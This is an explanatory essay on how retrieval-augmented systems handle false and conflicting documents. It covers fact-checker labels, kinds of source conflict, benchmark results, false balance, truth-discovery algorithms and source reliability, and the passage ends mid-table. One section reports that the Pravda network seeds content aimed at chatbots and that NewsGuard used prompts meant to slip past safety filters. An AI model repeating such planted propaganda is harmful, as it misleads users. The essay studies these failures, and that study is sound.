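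Verdicts can also become less certain. In September 2020, PolitiFact checked a guest on Tucker Carlson's television show who said that the coronavirus came from a laboratory. It rated the claim that the virus was man-made "Pants on Fire". Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* offers this check as an example of bias. PolitiFact withdrew the rating in May 2021. Its editors explained that the check had relied on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that other scientists now disputed this more widely. They now called the claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute.

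Suppose a developer had trained a detector on PolitiFact's ratings at the start of 2021, and a user asked in June of that year where the virus came from. The search might return three documents:

- a web page asserting that China built the virus as a weapon
- a news report that scientists want an investigation of both a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals
- an article from 2020 saying that scientists have debunked every version of the laboratory theory

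The detector would probably delete the page about a weapon, which would be reasonable. It might well delete the news report too, because the report shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a claim labelled false. The language model would then receive only the article from 2020, and its answer would present the question as closed even though many scientists considered it open.

PolitiFact left the original article online with a note on top, so readers could see what had changed and why. A classifier trained on the old label has no such note. To correct it, the developer has to notice the change and retrain it. A detector that looks claims up in a database is easier to correct, because someone only has to replace the entry. Until someone makes the correction, either detector will go on deleting the news report.

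### Every method starts by trusting someone

For many false claims, the verdict doesn't depend on the judge in this way. For example, the collection by Altuncu and colleagues includes a fact-check of the claim that HAARP, an American research station that studies the upper atmosphere, caused floods in Spain. Any competent fact-checker would reject that claim. If a filter deletes only claims like this, its user loses very little by not knowing which organisation supplied the labels.

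Such a filter may also do little good, because a capable model would probably reject the claim about HAARP unaided. A filter is more useful for errors that nobody would defend but a model may not recognise, such as the wrong founding date for a small company. Catching these depends more on looking things up than on judgement. The National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* lists hard numbers among the easiest things to check. A filter that checks only dates, amounts and names, and leaves contested claims alone, largely avoids the objection that it imposes one authority's opinions.

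The other reply to Schlichtkrull is that weighing sources also requires trusting some source first. If a model reads that a publisher has a poor record, the model is trusting whoever wrote that description. Schlichtkrull concedes that the description may be untrustworthy and that checking it requires more sources, which need checking as well, so "it's turtles all the way down". A background text can therefore establish trust only for a user who already trusts some sources. Schlichtkrull suggests letting users open a background text and follow its evidence as far as they like.

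Filters rest on trust nobody has justified, but so does every alternative. The objection to filters must therefore be that they usually rely on fewer judges, hide them, and leave no way to recover from their mistakes.

Adding more judges helps, as adding more detectors does, to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three independent fact-checkers are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Combining real fact-checkers helps less, because they often read the same evidence and sometimes one another's work. For example, PolitiFact cited Snopes in its article on DMX.

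Altuncu and colleagues add that a simple majority vote treats a careful organisation and a careless one as equals. They tried out a formula that would give each organisation its own weight:

credibility = (1/*m*) × Σ (±*c* / rank)

Here *m* is the number of factors, such as years of experience, number of fact-checks and average article length. For each factor, *c* is its importance, and rank is the organisation's place among all the fact-checkers. Each factor either raises or lowers an organisation's credibility score, and political bias lowers it. An organisation that came first for article length would gain *c*/*m*, and one that came tenth would gain a tenth of that. Altuncu and colleagues set every *c* to 1 because nobody has worked out better values, and they present the formula only as an illustration. But it lets an organisation raise its score by writing longer articles, which they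 would probably not defend. The score also depends on the judgement of whoever chose the factors.

### When one authority is enough

For some questions, one authority is the right choice because its decision makes the answer true. A shop sets the price of a kettle through its price list. Parliament's text settles the wording of a statute, and a regulator's approved label settles which doses of a drug it has approved. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards the Nobel Prize in Physics, so its own record settles that Röntgen won in 1901, while an encyclopaedia can only repeat the fact.

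Weighing sources would make answers about a shop's own prices worse. If the shop raises the price of a kettle from £30 to £35, ten comparison sites may keep showing £30 for a week, and a system that counted agreement among documents would give the old price. The shop doesn't need a detector to remove those ten pages. It can have its system search only the current price list and name that list in the answer, so that customers know where the price comes from.

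An authoritative source settles only the questions it has authority over. A statute's text doesn't settle how a court will read an ambiguous clause. A drug's label establishes the approved dose, but it is only evidence, though usually good evidence, about the best dose for a particular patient. A system that deletes a new clinical trial because it contradicts the label is wrongly using the approved dose as proof of the best dose.

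Even when one authority can settle a question, a collection of its documents can give the wrong answer if it holds several versions. Suppose a law sets a tax allowance of £10,000 and an amendment raises it to £12,000. The old and new texts may differ by one number, so a retriever will score them almost equally. Both are genuine, so a detector that looks for forgeries or unreliable publishers will pass both. Someone asking about an earlier tax year still needs the old text, so the system has to keep both versions, record when each was in force and work out which date the user is asking about.

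Medicine has authorities of a looser kind. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG*, use scientific papers as the standard for judging health pages on the web. Their system works in three stages:

1. It searches PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, splits the papers it finds into sentences, and ranks the sentences by how close their meaning is to the question. If a sentence doesn't match the medicines and diseases in the question, the system multiplies its score by a number below 1.
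2. A language model writes a reference text from the best sentences, with citations to the papers.
3. The system ranks web pages by how relevant they are and how well they agree with the reference text.

Upadhyay and Viviani report that, on two standard sets of health searches, this design retrieved relevant and accurate pages more effectively than the methods they compared it with. It also addresses much of Schlichtkrull's complaint about hidden judgement, because it ranks pages instead of deleting them as a filter would, and users can read the reference text and follow the citations.

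The authority may still be wrong. Upadhyay and Viviani warn that trusted sources may be less reliable than expected. The studies in a scientific archive also don't always agree. In the 1990s, many studies found that women who took hormone replacement therapy after the menopause had less heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, found that a common combination of hormones slightly raised the risk. The earlier studies had observed women who chose the treatment and were often healthier to begin with, whereas the trial assigned it at random.

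The system scores sentences without considering a paper's date or the strength of its method. Papers from before and after 2002 mention the same medicines and the same disease, so the score gives no reason to prefer the later ones. If the older sentences happened to match the question better, the language model would write a reference text in favour of the treatment, with real citations, and the system would move outdated web pages up the ranking. Preferring recent papers would help in this case, but a small new study can be worse than a large old one, so someone still has to decide how much each kind of study should count.

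## What if the documents disagree and none of them is false?

The 2002 hormone trial contradicted earlier studies, but all of them were genuine research. A detector with only two labels has to mark one side false or pass both without noting the conflict. Search results often disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites research in which Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) cites a newer finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. The 25% figure excludes ambiguous questions, which may explain some of the difference.

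### Why search results disagree

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements by cause and sets out how a good answer should handle each kind. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list that treats shared names and levels of detail as separate kinds. The examples in the table come from these two papers.

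| Kind | Example | What a true-or-false filter may do | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Delete the newest figure, if the detector's evidence is old | Gives the newest figure |
| Shared name | Peter Cusack is a musician on one page and a rugby league player on another | Delete the less famous man | Describes both men |
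| Level of detail | The *Titanic* sailed in "April 1912" or on "10th April 1912" | Delete the exact date, if the detector can't confirm it | Gives the exact date |
| Opinions or research findings | One page recommends fasting for type 2 diabetes, and another advises people with diabetes against it | Delete the side that its labels or evidence oppose | Explains both positions |
| Falsehood | One page dates the first episode of a television season to 4 April 2017, another to 30 May | Delete the wrong date | Gives 4 April and doesn't suggest any doubt |

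Filtering suits the last kind. It can also work for outdated information if the detector's evidence is current and the question is about the present.

Cattan and colleagues use a broader category, complementary information, for answers that differ but can all be right. For example, whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city. Their test is whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. If so, the model should combine them rather than present them as a debate. A detector that checks one page at a time can't apply this test, which requires comparing the pages with one another and with the question.

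### How well models recognise the kind of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues took 458 questions from existing collections known to produce conflicts, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question. They extracted the most relevant passage from each page, because Google's short previews often left out why the results differed. For "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, which referred to different events in the company's history.

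Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question independently and discussed any differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and falsehood in 5. Falsehood accounted for under 2% of the 297 disagreements. A filter that also deleted every outdated page would have dealt with only 67 of them. These shares don't describe the web as a whole, because the researchers chose the questions and Google had already ranked many poor pages low.

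Models often misidentified the kind of disagreement. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

The researchers then had six models answer the questions, and used another model to judge whether each answer handled the disagreement as its category required. With an ordinary prompt, an average of 64% of answers did. The average was 73% when the models were asked to identify the kind of conflict in a separate step before answering, 71% when they were asked to identify it while answering, and 89% when they were given the annotators' label. The share of answers containing the correct fact changed by at most 3 percentage points for any model, so the prompts mainly improved how models presented disagreement.

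The table shows the percentage of suitable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

| | Ordinary prompt | Names the conflict first | Given the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Nearly all the benefit of naming the conflict came on contested questions, where the model had tended to present only one side or strongly favour one. The score fell slightly on questions where the sources agreed. In a sample of unsuitable answers, the model often hedged on those questions, so looking for a conflict may sometimes have led it to report one that wasn't there.

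In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right kind of conflict 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much cheaper models that only choose from a list of options scored between 50.0% and 67.0%.

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better answers with a predicted label for the kind of disagreement, and the result depended on which model judged the answers. One judge rated 87.9% of answers suitable without a label and 91.6% with the label Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted, while the other rated 91.1% suitable without a label and 89.7% with the predicted one. Both judges found a clear improvement with the annotators' labels. Labelling the kind of disagreement therefore helps, but a model's predicted labels are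 sometimes too unreliable to be of much use.

Khatri and colleagues tested the detection of false documents by taking 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewriting one source for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered cases as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the unaltered ones. A system that relied on this label alone would miss nearly half of the planted errors, so classifying disagreements doesn't remove the need to detect false documents.

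In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a filter that kept only documents that didn't contradict one another with a system of their own that treats each kind of conflict differently. Their system ranks sources when facts conflict, prefers recent documents when the facts have changed, and presents every viewpoint when opinions differ. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 46.8% correctly with all the documents, 55.1% with the filter and 65.8% with their system.

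The filter was therefore better than doing nothing, even on questions with several valid answers. But sorting conflicts by kind worked clearly better. In another test, with conflicts written by GPT-4o, the full system scored 71.4%, compared with 63.5% when it treated every conflict as factual. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it slightly favoured the full system's format. Removing the system's notes about conflicts lowered its scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points, too little to explain its lead over the filter.

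### When a model leaves out a valid answer

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) studied questions about people and things that share a name. For example, "What is George Washington's occupation?" has different answers for the American president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Their dataset, WhoQA, contains 5,152 such questions, each with two to eight answers and a Wikipedia passage supporting each one.

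The researchers gave models one passage at a time, then all the passages together, and finally all the passages with some worked examples and a notice that the passages conflicted. They counted an answer based on the combined passages as correct only if it covered everyone.

| | One passage | All passages | All passages, with notice and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
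| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |

The models could easily find each answer but often failed to report them all. When GPT-3.5 missed every answer, its output was usually a note that several people had the name and a question about which one the user meant. That is reasonable in a conversation, but the test counted it as a failure. Qwen often gave only one person's details, so a user who didn't know about the others had no reason to ask. These models are now old, but the test shows that a model can omit valid answers even when every document is accurate and no filter has removed anything.

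Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of conflicts with newer models. Their collection, CONTEXTCONFLICT, has 5,781 items of six kinds. About 70% came unchanged from existing collections, and GPT-5 wrote conflicting evidence or added dates for the rest. Three kinds have a single correct answer:

- **Inferential conflicts:** lines of reasoning reach different conclusions, as when one of two diagnoses rests on a misapplied medical rule of thumb.
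- **Misinformation:** some of the evidence is false.
- **Temporal conflicts:** each piece of evidence was true at a different time.

The other three kinds are shared names, levels of detail and differing perspectives. For these, the model should write a summary that uses all the evidence, and the researchers score how unequally it draws on the documents. They measure how much each document raises the probability that a small language model gives to the summary, convert the results into shares, and calculate how unequal the shares are. With two documents, the score is the difference between the shares, so if one document accounts for 60% of the summary and the other for 40%, the score is 20. A score of zero means equal use. The two human raters agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of about 0.5), and the measure agreed with them about as well.

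| | Inferential, % correct | Misinformation, % correct | Temporal, % correct | Shared names, inequality | Detail, inequality | Perspectives, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
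| GPT-OSS 20B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

Among the three kinds of conflict that have a correct answer, most models did worst on inferential conflicts, and no model reached 50% on them. A document can contain true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, so a detector that checks each claim separately could pass it.

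All seven models relied most on whichever document came first. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the summary on shared names, which had about three documents on average. After the researchers shuffled the documents, whichever came first still had the largest share, 59.0%, so content doesn't explain the preference. The order of search results can therefore determine which Peter Cusack the answer mostly describes, and if a filter deletes the first result, another document takes its place.

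Yang and colleagues reduced this bias by adjusting the model's internal activity. They recorded the activity for each document alone and for all the documents together, then shifted the combined activity towards the average of the single-document recordings. On shared names, Llama 3.1 8B's inequality score fell from 41.5 to 30.8, and its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%. The much stronger GPT-OSS 20B gained only 0.9 points on temporal conflicts, but 10 on inferential ones. Like CrAM, which changes attention heads, the method needs access to the model's internals.

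### Training models to write out their judgement

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to judge the evidence in writing before they answer. The model works in three stages:

1. It marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, notes the key fact and grades the quality of the source.
2. It names the kind of conflict, using the five categories of Cattan and colleagues.
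3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

The researchers used 943 examples for training and validation and another 736 for testing. They kept four scores separate, because a model can improve on one and get worse on another. The table gives averages for the four models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The long prompt has 1,965 words and explains the whole procedure, and the short one has 40.

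| | Long prompt, untrained | Long prompt, trained | Short prompt, untrained | Short prompt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses when it should (F1) | 35.1 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 89.1 |
| Handles the conflict suitably | 74.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Supports and cites its claims | 69.9 | 82.5 | 7.3 | 82.7 |
| Adopts the correct answer | 62.3 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 69.1 |

Training's most consistent gain by far was in refusing to answer when the documents couldn't support an answer, which is a different problem from handling documents that disagree. The jump in cited claims under the short prompt is less impressive than it looks, because that prompt doesn't specify the citation format and uncited claims score zero. Training raised the score for adopting the correct answer in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, which include a medium-length prompt not shown here.

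Handling of conflicts improved by about 5 points, though the judges' ratings of it agreed only moderately with people's (a kappa of 0.41). Giving the trained models the correct conflict label added only 1.3 points on average. This suggests either that identifying the conflict was no longer these models' main difficulty, or that the judges were too inconsistent to detect a larger effect.

Writing out the judgement seems to help. When two of the models were trained on nearly the same examples without the written stages, they did worse on all four measures with the short prompt. An engineer or user can also check the written verdicts, whereas a filter deletes documents without showing why. However, the verdicts make the output about ten times longer.

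### Does showing disagreement create false balance?

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one of them. If a system reported every disagreement among its search results, a page claiming that vaccines cause autism could appear as one side of a scientific debate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces the problem to reporters applying a good habit, presenting both sides, to checkable facts as well as opinions. It also cites evidence that a false position can sway readers even when it comes with a fact-check.

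Cattan and colleagues don't recommend showing every disagreement. They ask for a neutral summary only when opinions or research findings really conflict, and want the model to disregard false sources. The danger is that the model chooses the wrong category. Before Khatri and colleagues altered anything, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some kind of disagreement on 25% of the 96 questions where the sources agreed. Some of those labels were for complementary information, which doesn't call for a debate, so they would only have made the answer longer.

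In tests by Cattan and colleagues, one-sided answers to contested questions were more common than false balance. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to only 36.2% of contested questions, compared with 78.4% of questions without a conflict. Designing a system only to avoid false balance would make its one-sided answers harder to fix.

Models also seem fairly resistant to false balance on well-known scientific questions. In *Consensus machines*, Hausfather (2025) found that even Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was surprisingly consistent in giving scientifically accurate answers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how three models respond to users sceptical of science, and none moved towards false balance. Llama used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus, while Mistral barely changed.

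That resistance may not hold when the sceptical view comes from retrieved documents. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes chatbots that drew on a collection of fringe science, with no change to the underlying model, and warns that such systems can give misleading answers that look knowledgeable. The collection leaves out the mainstream view, so asking the model to report disagreements among its documents would not bring that view in.

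Scores and user ratings can encourage false balance too. Yang and colleagues' inequality measure gives its best score to a summary that uses every document equally. In one of their examples, about whether to lengthen the school day, the evidence includes a single city's algebra programme and an estimate of the average effect across studies. A careful writer might give these different weight, and on a settled question equal use would be wrong. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that users rated neutral answers as less biased and of higher quality. Its example is the death penalty, on which people disagree about values, so the finding doesn't justify neutrality about vaccines.

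### Telling a live dispute from a settled question

The studies offer several ways to identify why documents disagree. A system can check whether one person could accept all the answers, which separates complementary information from real conflict. It can check whether each claim was ever true, which is how Yang and colleagues separate outdated information from falsehood. It can also look for differences in what researchers studied. Fasting might help one group of patients and harm another, so two findings that seem opposed could both be right. In *BioDivergence* (2026), a test built from biomedical abstracts, models must explain such differences. It had only seven direct contradictions, too few to score models on reliably.

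These tests don't settle the hardest choice, which is whether a disagreement is a dispute among researchers or a falsehood. Suppose a search returns seven pages that deny vaccines cause autism and three that assert it. Both answers can't be true, and neither the pages' dates nor the groups studied explain the difference. The system needs information about how strong the evidence is on each side. Large studies of children have found no link, and they are far better evidence than the page count, since another search might return mostly false pages.

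A measure of how far two sources differ can reveal a conflict without indicating which source is right, as Pham and Tran showed for conflicts between a document and a model's own knowledge. In their tests, one such measure averaged 0.375 on false documents when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not.

Cattan and colleagues' annotators judged each dispute from about nine search results, so even their labels partly reflect what Google returned. If a search finds only one side of a real dispute, the question looks settled. A fringe group that keeps disputing a settled question can also make it look open. Expert opinion can change too, as it did on the origin of the coronavirus, so a fixed list of settled questions would go out of date.

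When support is uneven, a system can keep the minority view but give it less space. For example, it can report that most large trials found no benefit and two small ones found some, and explain why the large trials count for more. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, it can answer "no", describe the evidence, and mention the contrary claim only to explain why it is wrong. Both answers require some way to judge which sources deserve more trust.

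## How can a system work out which sources to trust?

A system can look up publishers on a list of reliability ratings, but such lists leave out most of the web, and their compilers disagree about which publishers are unreliable. Alternatively, it can estimate reliability from the documents themselves by comparing what many sources claim about the same things. Computer scientists call this truth discovery, and they developed it for databases more than a decade before RAG existed.

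### Estimating truth and reliability together

Yin and colleagues (2007), in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*, started from two assumptions. Reliable sources mostly make true claims, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. At the start, the program knows neither which claims are true nor which sources are reliable, so it guesses one and uses the guess to improve the other:

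1. It gives every source the same reliability, such as 80%.
2. For each question, it uses the current reliabilities to work out how probable each answer is.
3. It sets each source's new reliability to the average probability of the answers that source gave.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the first round all sources count equally, so the result is a majority vote. Later rounds can overturn that result. If a source gave the likely answer to 95 out of 100 questions, its answer to the next question can outweigh those of two less reliable sources that contradict it.

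Step 2 needs a rule for combining sources. Yin and colleagues' program, TruthFinder, rates an answer by the chance that at least one of the sources giving it is right, and ignores the sources that give a different answer. Suppose one source that is 90% reliable gives the answer "yes" and two that are each 60% reliable give "no". "Yes" then gets 90% and "no" gets 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), though the two can't both be that probable. TruthFinder has a correction for this overconfidence, but it doesn't always go far enough. When Dong and colleagues ran a version of the program on data from online bookshops, it gave 46 shops an average accuracy of 91%. Checking the data against the book covers gave an average of 54%.

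A better rule for yes-or-no questions counts both sides. A source that is right with probability *p* gets this weight:

weight = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

A source's weight is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. When only one wrong answer is possible, this weight equals the logarithm of Dong and colleagues' likelihood ratio for the source. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the program can add up the weights on each side and compare the totals. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one that is right 50% of the time has 0. Below 50%, the weight is negative.

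Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first, and one source with a reliability of 90% supports "yes". The table shows what happens as more sources with a reliability of 60% support "no".

| Sources supporting "no" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 9/1.5² | 4 to 1 for "yes" |
| Six, independent | 1.5⁶/9 | 1.3 to 1 for "no" |
| Six, five of which copied the sixth | 9/1.5 | 6 to 1 for "yes" |

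If a good source supports "yes", two independent mediocre sources supporting "no" don't outweigh it, but six do, just barely. If five of those six copied the other, the six count as only one piece of evidence, and the case for "yes" is stronger than it was against two independent sources. A simple count of sites gives "no" in all three cases.

### When sources copy one another

Websites often copy from one another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give early examples of false information that spread from site to site, including an obituary of Steve Jobs published while he was alive. A system that rates a claim by how many sites repeat it would have counted each copy as more evidence that he was dead.

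Sites rarely disclose copying, so a program has to infer it. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than agreement alone. Two accurate sites will agree on most things even if neither copies the other, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes independently, since there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. Dong and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Suppose two sites each make mistakes 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other site.

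- Two independent sites give the same wrong answer to a question 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2/10). If one copies the other, they do so 16% of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40.
- Independent sites give the same right answer 64% of the time, compared with 77% if one copies. One shared right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2.
- One question on which the sites differ divides the odds by 5.

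The program then gives less weight to a suspected copier's vote. If it calculates a 99% chance that a site copies from another, and copiers copy 80% of their answers, the site's vote counts for about a fifth of a full vote. The vote still counts for something because the site may have found the answer itself.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, so the program includes it in the loop. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Source A is right about all five. Source D copies C exactly, and E copies C but adds an error. A majority vote follows C, D and E and gets three of the five employers wrong. The table shows how the program's estimates of reliability change.

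| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers it gets right | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Estimate after round 1 | 52% | 42% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Estimate after round 4 | 79% | 57% | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Estimate after round 11 | 97% | 61% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

After one round, the three sources that agree with one another have a slight lead. As the estimated probability that they share mistakes rises, the program gives them less weight, and by the fourth round it identifies all five employers correctly. The final estimates are very close to the true figures, although the program was given no correct answers.

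The method also worked on real data, though less dramatically. Dong and colleagues took 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops and checked the author lists for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote got 71% of the lists right. Estimating the shops' reliability raised this to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among ten of the shops that others seemed to copy most got only 58% right.

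Programs that estimate reliability without checking for copying can score lower than a simple vote, as they did in one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, where 80% of the sources were copiers. Because a group of copiers agrees on everything, the program rates the group as reliable and gives it more weight, so its answers win even more often.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it republishes content from Russian state media, influencers and government bodies through sites that seem independent. A system should count these sites as one source.

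In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard reported how ten leading chatbots handled false claims from the Pravda network. It tested 15 claims, putting each to the chatbots in three ways, according to the German broadcaster DW: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of cases and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. NewsGuard and others suspected that the network was really aimed at language models, which would absorb its claims in training or find them through search.

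NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims two months later. That rate counts failures to respond, so the comparable rate for March is 52%. The chatbots may have improved, but some of the drop could also be due to a different choice of claims.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that the network had manipulated the models. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

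The 34 citations came from questions about very specific claims that few outlets except the Pravda sites had covered, such as details of supposed biological laboratories. None came from questions about well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. If the only pages that match a question come from Pravda sites, the chatbot receives those pages.

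The pattern is convincing, though 13 questions is a small sample. The conclusion doesn't rule out manipulation, because a network's owners can fill a data void deliberately, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Their test is better evidence of where chatbots fail than of what the owners intend.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested chatbots only on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI chose the subjects on which failure was most likely, so these figures don't mean that chatbots became 14 times worse after Alyukov and colleagues' test.

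The British think tank Demos studied a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under European Union sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported the organisation's claims, 31% used them without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them. In September, the press freedom group RSF also found material from sanctioned Russian state outlets in chatbots' answers, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

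Detecting copies would help with part of this problem. The system would count a hundred sites that share the same errors as little more than one vote, so on a subject that independent newspapers have covered, the newspapers would easily outvote them. In a data void, that one vote still wins because no other source opposes it, but the system would be less confident in the result. If thirty independent sites that are each right 60% of the time agreed on a claim, it would be almost certain, but if 29 of them had copied the other one, it would be only 60% likely. A careful system could then report that it had found a single weak source.

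The discount also shows the flaw in requiring a minimum number of sites. Two copies of the same article on different sites would satisfy MIRAGE's two-site requirement. The rule should count independent sources, which is harder when respectable sites repeat the material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages. A program that looks only at the site would count such an article as a second and much better source for the same claim.

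GDI suggests excluding sites that investigators have attributed to hostile states. Filtering by site suits this case well because excluding a site that only republishes propaganda removes little original content. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and filtering doesn't supply reliable sources on topics that lack them. The chatbot would still need to tell the user that it had found no reliable source.

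### Reliability estimates in a RAG system

Truth discovery was designed for tables, in which every source gives values for the same fields. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ordinary text. Its system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has a language model answer the question from that source's documents alone, so each source gets one vote, however many pages it has published.

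Before anyone uses the system, it estimates how reliable the sources are:

1. It takes a set of test questions and gets an answer to each one from every source.
2. It checks whether the source's documents support the answer, and replaces any unsupported answer with "I don't know".
3. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
4. It picks the answer with the highest total weight, starting with equal weights for all sources.
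5. It sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out every "I don't know".
6. It turns the reliabilities into new weights and repeats steps 4 to 6.

The weight is *Nw* − 1, where *w* is the reliability and *N* is the number of sources, used in place of the number of possible answers. A source that guessed at random among *N* answers would be right 1/*N* of the time, so its weight would be 0. This formula is simpler than the logarithm but has the same purpose.

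When a user asks a question, RA-RAG checks its sources from most to least reliable, skips those with nothing relevant, and stops once it has four answers. It then takes a vote weighted by the sources' estimated reliability. One test question was when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* would begin. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. RA-RAG had estimated the two wrong sources to be 26% and 32% reliable, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. It had estimated the correct source to be 89% reliable, which gave it a weight of 4.34, so November 2017 won by 4.34 to 1.48.

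Step 2 removes answers that the language model supplied from memory. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents, it correctly answered "I don't know" only 51% of the time. In 26% of cases it gave the right answer anyway. Without this step, RA-RAG would credit those answers to a source that didn't contain them, so a bad source with few relevant documents could be rated reliable because of what the model already knew. Step 2 raised the share of "I don't know" answers to 91%. In a test with four bad sources of this kind and one good one, it raised the accuracy of the final answers from 49.0% to 53.7%. Using the sources' true reliabilities would have given 54.1%.

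For the main tests, Hwang and colleagues built artificial sources from true and false documents written by GPT-4o-mini. The hardest test had nine sources, each with documents on 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
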